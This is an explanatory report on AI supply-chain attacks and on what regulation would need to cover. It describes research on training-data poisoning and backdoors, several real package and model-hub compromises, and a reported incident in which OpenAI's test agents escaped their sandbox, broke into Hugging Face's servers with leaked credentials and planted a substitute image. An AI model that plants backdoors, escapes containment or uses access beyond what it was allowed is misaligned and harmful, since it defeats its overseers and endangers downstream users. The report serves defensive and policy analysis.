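# AI governance and upstream attacks: what current frameworks cover and what regulation would need to require

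## What an upstream attack is, and how it reaches many AI products

An upstream attack on AI targets the training data, models, software or chips that developers build with, rather than the finished product. Because many companies build with the same components, a single attack can alter the products of companies whose own systems the attacker never broke into, and those companies may sell the altered products without knowing it.

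Most of these products run on a model, which is a large set of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. Whoever controls the data or the training process therefore has some control over how the model later behaves for people who never saw either. Inspecting the weights does not readily show which documents shaped them.

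### The supply chain, stage by stage

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The recipient is downstream, and may also be upstream of someone else. The paper maps relationships among about 9,700 organisations using public documents, so private deals are missing. The result looks more like a network with loops than a line, though the work still has a usual order.

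It begins with collecting data, which for language models largely means text from the web. Much of that text comes through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes this archive of over 300 billion pages as foundational for training most large language models. Control at this stage is split among several parties. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes the creators who write a page, the hosts that store it, the aggregators who decide that it belongs in a dataset, and the users who train on it. Creators and hosts may not know that an aggregator has picked up their page.

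The next stage is pre-training, the long first round of training on the largest body of data, which produces a base model with general abilities. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral control this stage, often using computers supplied by a cloud company. They also decide how much outsiders learn about the data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) distinguishes proprietary models, open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) and the few fully open models, whose makers also release the data and training code. Even open-weight developers may withhold their data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that the training data of Llama 3 and Mixtral, two leading open-weight models of the time, was not public and that little was known about how it was made.

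Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training that adapts a base model to a task or a field. Companies often share control of this step. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two companies that sell AI assistants to attorneys. They contribute their own legal data, while OpenAI contributes the base model and the computers that run the fine-tuning. Specialist firms may also work between the base model's developer and the company selling the product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists data processing, fine-tuning and monitoring among the services these firms sell.

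A finished model reaches other companies in one of two ways. The developer can keep the weights and answer requests over the internet, or publish the weights on a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that hosts models and datasets for others to download. In the second case, the hub's operator controls the site from which everyone downloads the weights. Later versions reach companies the same way. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats updates as a separate stage because they spread automatically, often without anyone reviewing them.

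At integration, a product maker connects the model to an interface, documents and other software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a reference system that runs from data collection to the answers users see and combines 48 open-source projects. The product maker chooses these components but usually does not maintain them. In the last stage, a hospital, a law firm or a member of the public uses the product, and developers can then feed users' responses back into training data.

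### What counts as an upstream attack

Each stage above ends at a platform boundary, the point where data, a model or software passes from one organisation's control to another's. An upstream attack happens on one side of such a boundary and does its damage on the other. Tricking a chatbot with a cleverly worded prompt is not an upstream attack, because it targets the finished product.

Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger. Model tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's weights, files or training process. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy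 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a somewhat broader term, model poisoning, which includes building a malicious model from scratch and offering it for download. A rule that covered only tampering would miss such a model, because nobody has tampered with it.

All of these are attacks on integrity, the property that something has not been changed without authority. Copying a company's weights without authority instead breaches confidentiality, the property that nobody has seen or taken something without authority, and may leave every file intact. Poisoning may involve no theft, so a legal duty to prevent or report the theft of weights does not by itself cover someone who alters them.

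"Integrity" has a second meaning in the technical literature. Vassilev and colleagues say an integrity violation occurs when an attacker forces an AI system to misperform in the way the attacker wants. In this sense, a model can suffer an integrity violation even if its file is identical to the one its developer published. A drafter has to choose one meaning or cover both.

The phrase "without authority" also needs careful definition. Batzolis and colleagues classify attackers by their access. Outsiders can only plant material where a developer will pick it up. Insiders, such as people who label training data, work on the data directly. Operators of model hubs and maintainers of software libraries handle components in transit. A labeller has permission to edit the data, so one who corrupts it on purpose does not break a rule that prohibits only unauthorised access.

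### Two ways across a boundary

In some attacks, the attacker puts text or images on a site, and other companies bring them into their own systems when they collect data. The attacker doesn't have to break into a developer's systems, so the developer has no break-in to detect. If several developers collect from the same source, the same planted material can end up in otherwise unrelated models.

In other attacks, the attacker compromises a shared software library, model file or update channel. The compromise then spreads through ordinary downloads and updates to every product that depends on that component, as happened with malicious model files on Hugging Face.

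A corrupted library is easier to repair than a model that has learned from planted content. The library's maintainer can name the bad version and publish a clean one. Planted content has no version number, and deleting the page does not remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, to remove the influence of particular data exactly, developers must retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier saved copy. Approximate methods take less computation but give weaker guarantees.

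The two routes are also connected, because a base model trained on planted content becomes a compromised component, and everyone who builds on it may inherit the problem. Fine-tuning does not reliably fix this, since researchers have produced backdoors that survive it.

### An invented example: one altered web page

In a hypothetical case, an attacker gets into a regional pharmacists' association's website and changes one number on a page about a rarely prescribed children's medicine, so that the maximum dose is ten times too high. This example assumes that a model trained on the page learns the wrong dose. It takes experiments to determine how much text an attacker really needs to alter.

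The association is best placed to notice the change. Its administrator could see an unfamiliar login or an edit that no one on staff made, and any pharmacist who read the page could spot the wrong dose. But if a pharmacist spots it after nine days and the association corrects it, the crawler that came on day four will already have copied the error.

Common Crawl's staff would see one successfully copied page among the 2.2 billion in the November 2026 archive. Comparing it with an earlier copy would show that a number had changed, but web pages change all the time. The association's correction does not change the stored copy. *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Common Crawl's reply to criticism over publishers' removal requests, explains that the organisation cannot edit an archive file after publication without breaking its integrity. Common Crawl instead filters the address out of later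 crawls and makes the page inaccessible through its public tools, but anyone who has already downloaded the archive still has the wrong dose.

A research group now makes a public dataset from the crawl. FineWeb, a real dataset that Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl archives, gives an idea of what the group could see. The *FineWeb Datasheet* lists automatic filters for web address, language, repetition, text quality and near-duplicates. The altered page would probably pass them all, because it is fluent English on a respectable site and none of the filters checks whether a statement is true. Hugging Face removed near-duplicates only within each crawl, so a dataset made the same way could well contain both last year's correct page and the altered one. Anybody who compared the two would find the discrepancy, but nobody has a reason to look. The group does preserve some provenance, the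 record of where data came from and what was done to it. Each FineWeb record includes the web address, the date of the crawl and the archive file it came from, which would let an investigator who already suspected the page trace it in minutes.

The developer of a base model downloads the dataset and checks its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. The hash matches because the dataset is exactly what the research group published, and the false dose was already in it when the fingerprint was computed. Datasets of this scale are too large for people to read. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model whose developers started from 252.6 billion web documents and pruned them by machine. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult. The developer can still test the trained model, but a tester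 would notice the problem only by asking about this medicine. The developer then publishes the weights on a model hub. Nobody downstream can find the false sentence by searching the weights, because they don't store it as text.

Three companies build on the model. One makes a chatbot for hospital doctors, one an assistant for a pharmacy's customers, and one a revision app for nursing students. Each could have found the problem by testing its product on children's doses, but none does. Eventually a doctor sees a dose that looks wrong, but it seems like the sort of mistake language models make anyway. If the doctor reports it, the chatbot's maker patches that one answer, and the pharmacy and the app's maker never hear about it. Batzolis and colleagues note that the organisation deploying a system typically knows little about the decisions made upstream. In this example, it cannot tell an attack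 from an error.

Sheh and Geappen compare this with food. A food manufacturer records the supplier and batch number of each ingredient, so if one product is contaminated, it can tell the supplier, who can warn everyone else who bought from the same batch. The nearest equivalent in AI is an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that went into a system. Suppliers can back the entries with attestations, which are signed statements about how a component was made that others can check. With such records, people could trace the doctor's complaint from the chatbot to the model to the dataset and then warn the other two companies, though someone would still have to suspect the dataset first.

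### Four kinds of framework

The rules that might apply to a case like this differ in what they can make a company do.

Binding law applies whether or not a company agrees to it. A regulator or court can order the company to act and penalise it if it does not. Under the EU AI Act, for example, many breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Such laws attach duties to defined roles and categories, so who must do what depends on the definitions. In the AI Act, a provider develops a system or model and markets it, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and others can build it into many systems. A high-risk AI system is one for use in listed sensitive areas or as a safety component of a regulated product.

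An official code of practice spells out how a company can meet a broader legal duty. A public body writes or approves the code, and companies choose whether to sign it. A regulator can measure a signatory's conduct against the code. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duty and must show that it meets it in some other way.

Bodies such as NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish voluntary standards, which are not binding on their own. Vassilev and colleagues state that their document does not have the force of law. Some standards allow certification, including ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and an auditor can refuse the certificate. A standard becomes binding when a statute, a government purchaser or a private contract requires it.

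A company policy is a set of rules that a company writes for itself and that its management can change. It binds the company's staff and can bind suppliers through their contracts. Outsiders usually cannot enforce it, but a company that misdescribes its policy in public may be liable under consumer-protection or securities law.

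## What experiments show about poisoned training data

In published experiments, planting a behaviour in a model has taken from a few hundred to several hundred thousand documents, more than the one altered page assumed to teach a model a wrong dose in the pharmacists' example. The number depends largely on what the attacker wants the model to do. For some attacks, it hardly depends on how much clean data the developer uses, which is a problem for any rule that measures poisoning as a percentage of the training data.

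### Getting planted material into a dataset

Much of the early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was realistic for ten large image datasets. These datasets list the images' web addresses instead of storing the images, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and republishing them raises copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately. The maintainers may have checked an address when they listed it, but whoever controls it now decides what it shows. Website owners often let their domain names lapse, and then anyone can buy them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with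 hundreds of millions of images each.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes a test in which researchers bought a few lapsed domains that image datasets still linked to. They served no images from the domains, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and the model they trained on the result mislabelled a chosen image in 60% of cases. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used lapsed domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none.

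Developers train models on snapshots that Wikipedia produces on a published schedule. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot for good.

The two weaknesses need different remedies. If a dataset's maintainers publish a hash of each image, users can detect images that have changed since they were listed. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, though the checks also reject harmless changes, such as resizing. Hashes don't help with a Wikipedia snapshot, because it already contains the error when it is published, as did the dataset with the pharmacists' page. Holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them helps there, as does copying articles in an unpredictable order.

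Text on ordinary websites must also get through a developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment under a web page would get through in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, found comments on 3.4% of them, and replaced those comments with test text in their own copies, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the copies through the filters behind Dolma 3, the dataset used for the open model Olmo 3. They estimated that 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would reach the training data. That rate is low, but all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate applies to one set of filters, and websites' defences against automated posting could make the true figure lower.

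### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. If an attacker needed a fixed share, large models would be harder to poison than small ones, because developers train large models on more text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments involving researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Larger models were trained on more text, with about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter in the main runs. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. These were designed to create a harmless backdoor that would make the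 model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. If the attack had required 0.1% of the text, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

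Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in two smaller sets of tests. One used a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

The team acknowledges that the main experiment leaves a lot open. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more poisoned documents. The team also stopped before post-training, the later rounds of training that turn a base model into an assistant or another product. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, so it was possible that normal development would remove much of the effect.

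### Whether the effect survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor from pretraining through post-training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used three rounds of clean post-training to turn each into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's code.

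The backdoor persisted in the largest agent. With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, this agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests that contained the trigger, and in about 51% of all attempts on those requests. The trigger in these tests was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. When the trigger was an odd string of characters, the agent issued the command on only 10.5% of requests. The poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones on normal tasks.

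However, 0.1% of that text is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the odd-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, in a single run. With 250 documents, none of five runs produced a working backdoor. The 250-document figure from Souly and colleagues therefore does not apply to this attack.

These results also do not show that the number of poisoned documents alone decides the outcome. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the odd-string trigger, one run at each model size gave success rates of 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The poisoned share of the training data was highest for the smallest model, so the share does not explain the pattern either. Chance probably plays a large part, because even at the full dose, success rates in three otherwise identical runs of the middle model with the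 ordinary-text trigger ranged from 24% to 84%.

Fine-tuning gives cleaner evidence because researchers can do many more runs. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents with hidden tool-use backdoors, reports 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with varying amounts of clean and poisoned data. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor met that threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the work of Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher.

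The best evidence that later training helps comes from Graf and colleagues, who planted opinions instead of backdoors, using text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary instruction training shrank the gap to 2.6 points. In a model with 65 million parameters, the gap fell only from 18.6 points to 7.4.

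Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the backdoor. One possible reason for the difference is that an opinion affects everyday answers, which later training can change, while a backdoor affects only answers to prompts with its trigger, which clean training data does not contain. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

### False medical facts

*Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) reports the experiment closest to the pharmacists' example. Alber and colleagues replaced part of The Pile, a public training dataset, with articles containing medical misinformation. They used no trigger and aimed to make the model repeat the false claims in ordinary answers. When the articles made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the models gave more harmful answers than clean ones. They also scored as well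 as the clean models on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital comparing scores would have had no reason to prefer a clean model.

In one test, 0.001% meant about 2,000 articles, so it is doubtful that a single altered page would be enough, although a rarely mentioned medicine has fewer correct pages to compete with the false one. Alber and colleagues did not test whether the number of articles an attacker needs stays constant as the dataset grows. Their estimate of about 40,000 articles for a larger model assumes that the attacker needs the same share. If false facts behave like the gibberish backdoor, that estimate is too high.

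### Data that looks clean

A dataset can also change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader would object to. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the experiment, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it write lists of numbers. They discard any response that contains anything else, then fine-tune a "student" model on the lists. The student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. The two models must share the same starting weights, so the effect does not pass to every model trained on the data.

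Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. In their tests it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a common method that uses less computing power by training a small add-on to the model, and only at some settings. It also generally faded if the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. These results narrow the risk but do not remove it, since many companies use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service, and OpenAI does not disclose which method that service uses.

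*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that clean data can make poisoned data more effective. The researchers told a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the student answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

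According to the paper, the model cannot separate the name from the task when trained on the 5,000 lists alone, because every example contains both. The clean lists supply the contrast. In tests that varied the mix within a fixed total of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and vanished when all of them were. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned lists.

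Clarke and colleagues got similar results without subliminal learning. In one experiment, 600 examples of obsolete bird names made a model write like someone from the nineteenth century, and another experiment used a small image classifier. The models were small and nearly all the tests used fine-tuning, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to pre-training. Even so, the results are a problem for a rule that relies on auditing each dataset separately. An auditor could train a model on a suspicious dataset, see nothing wrong and approve it, but the same data could create a backdoor once a developer mixed it with clean data from another supplier.

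### The Pravda network: training or live search

Researchers produced all of these effects in their own experiments. The best-known claim about a real campaign concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian content in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them 33% of the time, which NewsGuard presented as evidence that the network was influencing AI models by flooding the web with articles.

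*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found much lower rates in an audit of four chatbots. Disinformation was repeated in 5% of the answers, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. Most of these references appeared in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. The paper therefore attributes them to gaps in the available sources rather than to successful manipulation.

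The two percentages are not directly comparable. NewsGuard's prompts included leading questions and requests written as if by a propagandist, which tend to produce more false answers. Both audits were also small, and their results depend heavily on the mix of questions.

More importantly for anyone drafting regulation, neither audit shows that training on the articles changed any model. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so they can repeat a page that appeared after their training ended. Seven of the chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited specific Pravda articles, which suggests they found them through search. To isolate the effect of training, a researcher would have to switch search off and compare models trained with and without the network's articles.

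The distinction also determines who can fix the problem. A search operator can remove a site from its results the same day, while a developer whose model has learned a false claim may have to retrain the model. A rule that covers only training data would not apply to false pages that a chatbot finds while answering. The Pravda case is much stronger support for a rule on the sources that chatbots search than for one on training data.

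### What this means for thresholds

A regulation might require developers to act only if poisoned material made up at least 0.001% of their training data. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues would exceed that threshold in the 600-million-parameter model but fall well below it in the 13-billion-parameter model, although both models have the same working backdoor. A developer could also get below the threshold by adding clean data without removing any poisoned material, which would have made the backdoor stronger in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues.

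For backdoors, the evidence against a percentage threshold is good. It covers pre-training datasets that vary twentyfold in size and fine-tuning datasets that vary a hundredfold, and *SilentCall* reaches the same conclusion with a different behaviour. The pre-training evidence stops at 13 billion parameters, far below the largest commercial models, and most of it concerns simple behaviours. But a percentage threshold only makes sense if extra clean data reliably protects a model, and these experiments provide no reason to assume it does.

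The evidence does not justify writing "250 documents" into law instead. Researchers measured that number for one harmless backdoor, before post-training. The hidden tool use in *SilentCall* took about 1,000 examples, and 2,500 documents barely affected the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. A limit of 250 could also be far too high for some untested behaviour.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text after training on partly corrupted data. The damage grew roughly as Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A standard for general data quality could therefore set a maximum percentage of corrupted text, but that limit should not count as protection against backdoors.

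Any numerical threshold would also be hard to apply, because a developer can count only the poisoned documents it has found. A random sample of documents from a web-scale dataset would very probably include none of the 250 poisoned ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that no single organisation can fully vet the outside data and models it uses, and that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely. A duty to control sources and keep records can apply before anyone has found a poisoned document. If a developer confirms that someone deliberately planted material, it should have a duty to investigate, however small the share of the data.

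## Attacks on model files, software packages and hosting sites

An attacker can also target the finished components that AI companies download, such as software packages and model files, or the sites that host them. Several such attacks happened in 2026, and investigators documented them far better than any real case of data poisoning. In the real incidents described here, the intruders stole credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) or ran their own programs on other people's computers. No investigator has reported that any of these incidents changed a model's behaviour. The known cases of someone swapping or editing a downloadable model to change its answers are researchers' demonstrations.

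### TanStack: official releases with malicious code

TanStack is a set of free software libraries for building web applications. Its maintainers publish them on npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download shared packages. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which draws on TanStack's post-mortem. One of the packages had about 12.7 million downloads a week.

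According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*, the attacker's code took over the automated system that builds and publishes TanStack's releases, so the attacker did not need anybody's npm password. Programmers who downloaded the malicious versions were therefore getting official releases from the usual place.

Signing is also a limited defence because a signed provenance record identifies the system that built a package but does not show whether an attacker controlled that system at the time. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in August attackers released ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance.

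An outside researcher spotted the TanStack attack within 20 minutes, according to traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of the maintainers' account. TanStack had no alarm of its own, and the news site devtake quotes the maintainers as writing, "We learned about the compromise from a third party." They also thought it lucky that the malicious code had made their tests fail. The malicious files stayed available for hours after the discovery because npm's rules prevented the maintainers from immediately withdrawing packages that other packages depended on.

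By then the attack had spread, because the packages carried a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It stole credentials from developers' computers and infected other packages. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the campaign to a hacking group called TeamPCP and reports that over 170 packages were compromised that day on npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python.

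Some of those packages belong to the AI supply chain. The list in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) includes the libraries that programs use to send requests to Mistral AI's models, and guardrails-ai, which checks model outputs. Malicious code in either could in principle change what passes between a product and its model without changing the model. However, the published accounts describe credential theft, and none reports altered answers.

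### What the worm reached at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, describes the company's own losses. The malware infected two employees' devices, entered some of the internal code repositories those employees could open, and took a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the attacker reached customer data or production systems, or altered any software. The company had been introducing settings that would have blocked the new package, but the two devices did not have them yet.

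The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. A computer uses the signature to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI, so anyone with a copied certificate might be able to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI did not say whether the attacker took the certificates. It replaced them as a precaution, re-signed its apps and gave Mac users several weeks to update.

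The breach of confidentiality therefore put the integrity of downstream software at risk before anyone altered a file. If a regulator had asked OpenAI only whether its published software had changed, the company could have truthfully said no while the exposed certificates were still valid.

OpenAI confirmed that its published software had no unauthorised modifications. It also reviewed every notarization (Apple's approval of a Mac app) and found none that its own staff had not requested. It did not describe a comparable record for the Windows certificate, but it reported no sign of malicious software signed with any of its certificates.

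These findings concern OpenAI's systems only. Sharma points out in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that even when a supplier can describe what happened in its own environment, its customers still have to investigate theirs. A hospital that uses ChatGPT might also run a web application built with TanStack, and OpenAI's statement would not help it find out whether the worm had reached its machines.

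Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was another victim and received a ransom demand. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruder got no further than the company's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The company then gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs for a separate audit, which found no tampering with the code that users receive. The audit is stronger evidence than the company's own report, although it relied on logs that Grafana Labs kept.

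The effects of stolen credentials can take months to appear. In September, four months after the TanStack attack, the security company CrowdSec reported that somebody had used a GitHub token linked to the attack to copy about 170 of its private repositories. The token came from a former employee's account, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). Removing a bad package stops new infections, but any stolen token keeps working until somebody cancels it.

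Stealing credentials was the main aim of about 52.5% of software supply-chain incidents, according to an analysis by the data-security company Rubrik cited in Trent's *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (2026). The attacks continued in October, when attackers put credential-stealing code into a package from Tensorlake, an AI infrastructure company (Socket, *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack*, 2026).

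### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was measuring how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out through a flaw in the system that supplied them with software packages. They then went to Hugging Face because they inferred it might host solutions to their test.

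At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that users had left exposed online. They also uploaded datasets designed to exploit the servers that process new uploads. The datasets first caused the servers to disclose some of the company's internal credentials and later to run the agents' commands. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

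Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they entered its production systems. Its security tools had issued warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI had received an earlier warning on 5 July, when its staff found that somebody had taken over the package system. They made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

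Neither company's account suggests that the agents tried to alter a model that other people download. But the agents had extensive access, and Hugging Face could rule out changes more convincingly for some files than for others.

The evidence is best for the company's published software packages and container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company verified that these were clean. Eleven days later, the company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary of that account, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the files matched their expected hashes. This match is convincing as long as the intruder could not also change the list of expected hashes.

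The evidence about Hugging Face's own source code is less clear. The agents obtained write access to it. OpenAI reports that on 13 July they modified a private repository, proposed a change to the code and triggered an automated process that runs on proposed changes. The change never reached a release. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches (separate working copies of the code). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports a narrower finding, that no unauthorised change shipped. Only the narrower version fits easily with OpenAI's account. The reviewers may have examined what remained after the agents' branch was gone, but neither company has explained the difference.

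Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with the models and datasets that users publish. This is a weaker claim than verifying that the files are clean, and the company did not describe in its disclosure how it had checked. Tampering is also harder to detect in these files because users change their own models all the time. One agent had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. If an intruder uses a valid token to replace a model, the hub records what looks like an ordinary update by the owner. The owner is best placed to recognise a false update, and Hugging Face did advise users to review recent activity on their accounts.

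The agents wrote to some public datasets to pass commands to servers they had taken over and to store stolen files. OpenAI reports that one agent repurposed a public dataset repository in this way but does not say whose it was. Hugging Face presumably did not count this as tampering because the writes did not corrupt data that anyone relied on. A statutory definition of model or dataset tampering would have to specify whether such writes count.

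Outside experts have not published a check of Hugging Face's files. Both companies hired forensic specialists, but noze listed independent confirmation among the questions that the timeline left open. In August, METR, which independently evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a colleague from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises for the review. They investigated why the agents behaved as they did, which is a separate question from whether any file on Hugging Face had changed.

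The agents did replace a trusted component at OpenAI. From 9 July, one agent exploited a flaw in the package system to store an image of its choosing under a trusted image's name. Any test machine that later requested the trusted image by name could have received and run the substitute, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Of the July events, this comes closest to a completed upstream attack, although it stayed inside one company.

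### Abandoned account names

Names can also mislead people who download from a public hub. Hugging Face identifies each model by its owner's account name followed by the model's name. Developers often write this address into their software, which then fetches whatever the hub currently holds at that address.

Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that after an owner deleted an account, someone else could register the old name and upload a different model at the same address. The researchers did this with abandoned names that still appeared in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, uploading models with code that gave them remote access. When they deployed these models from the catalogues, they gained access to the cloud environment in which the models ran. After Unit 42 reported the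 problem, Google began scanning for abandoned names every day.

This was a proof of concept, and the researchers attacked only deployments they had set up themselves. Even so, a rule against changes made "without authority" might miss this attack, because the attacker neither breaks into an account nor edits anyone's file, and anyone can register an available name on the hub. Such a rule might also miss a data labeller who corrupts data on purpose.

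Developers can protect themselves by requesting an exact version instead of the latest one. reddotrocket's *Silent Injection* describes how to do this on Hugging Face, where each saved version has its own hash. If a new owner puts another model at the address, the requested version will not be there and the download will fail. This also helps when an intruder replaces a model through its real owner's account, but not when the developer chose a malicious version in the first place.

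### Model files that run code

Some file formats can hold program instructions as well as weights, and a computer runs those instructions when it opens the file. The best-known is pickle, a general-purpose format for saving data in Python. Hubs scan uploads for dangerous instructions, but scanners miss some. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged two models containing malicious code. Whoever made the files had damaged them so that the scan failed but the malicious code still ran. Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the uploader was probably testing the method, and the case does not show that anyone was harmed.

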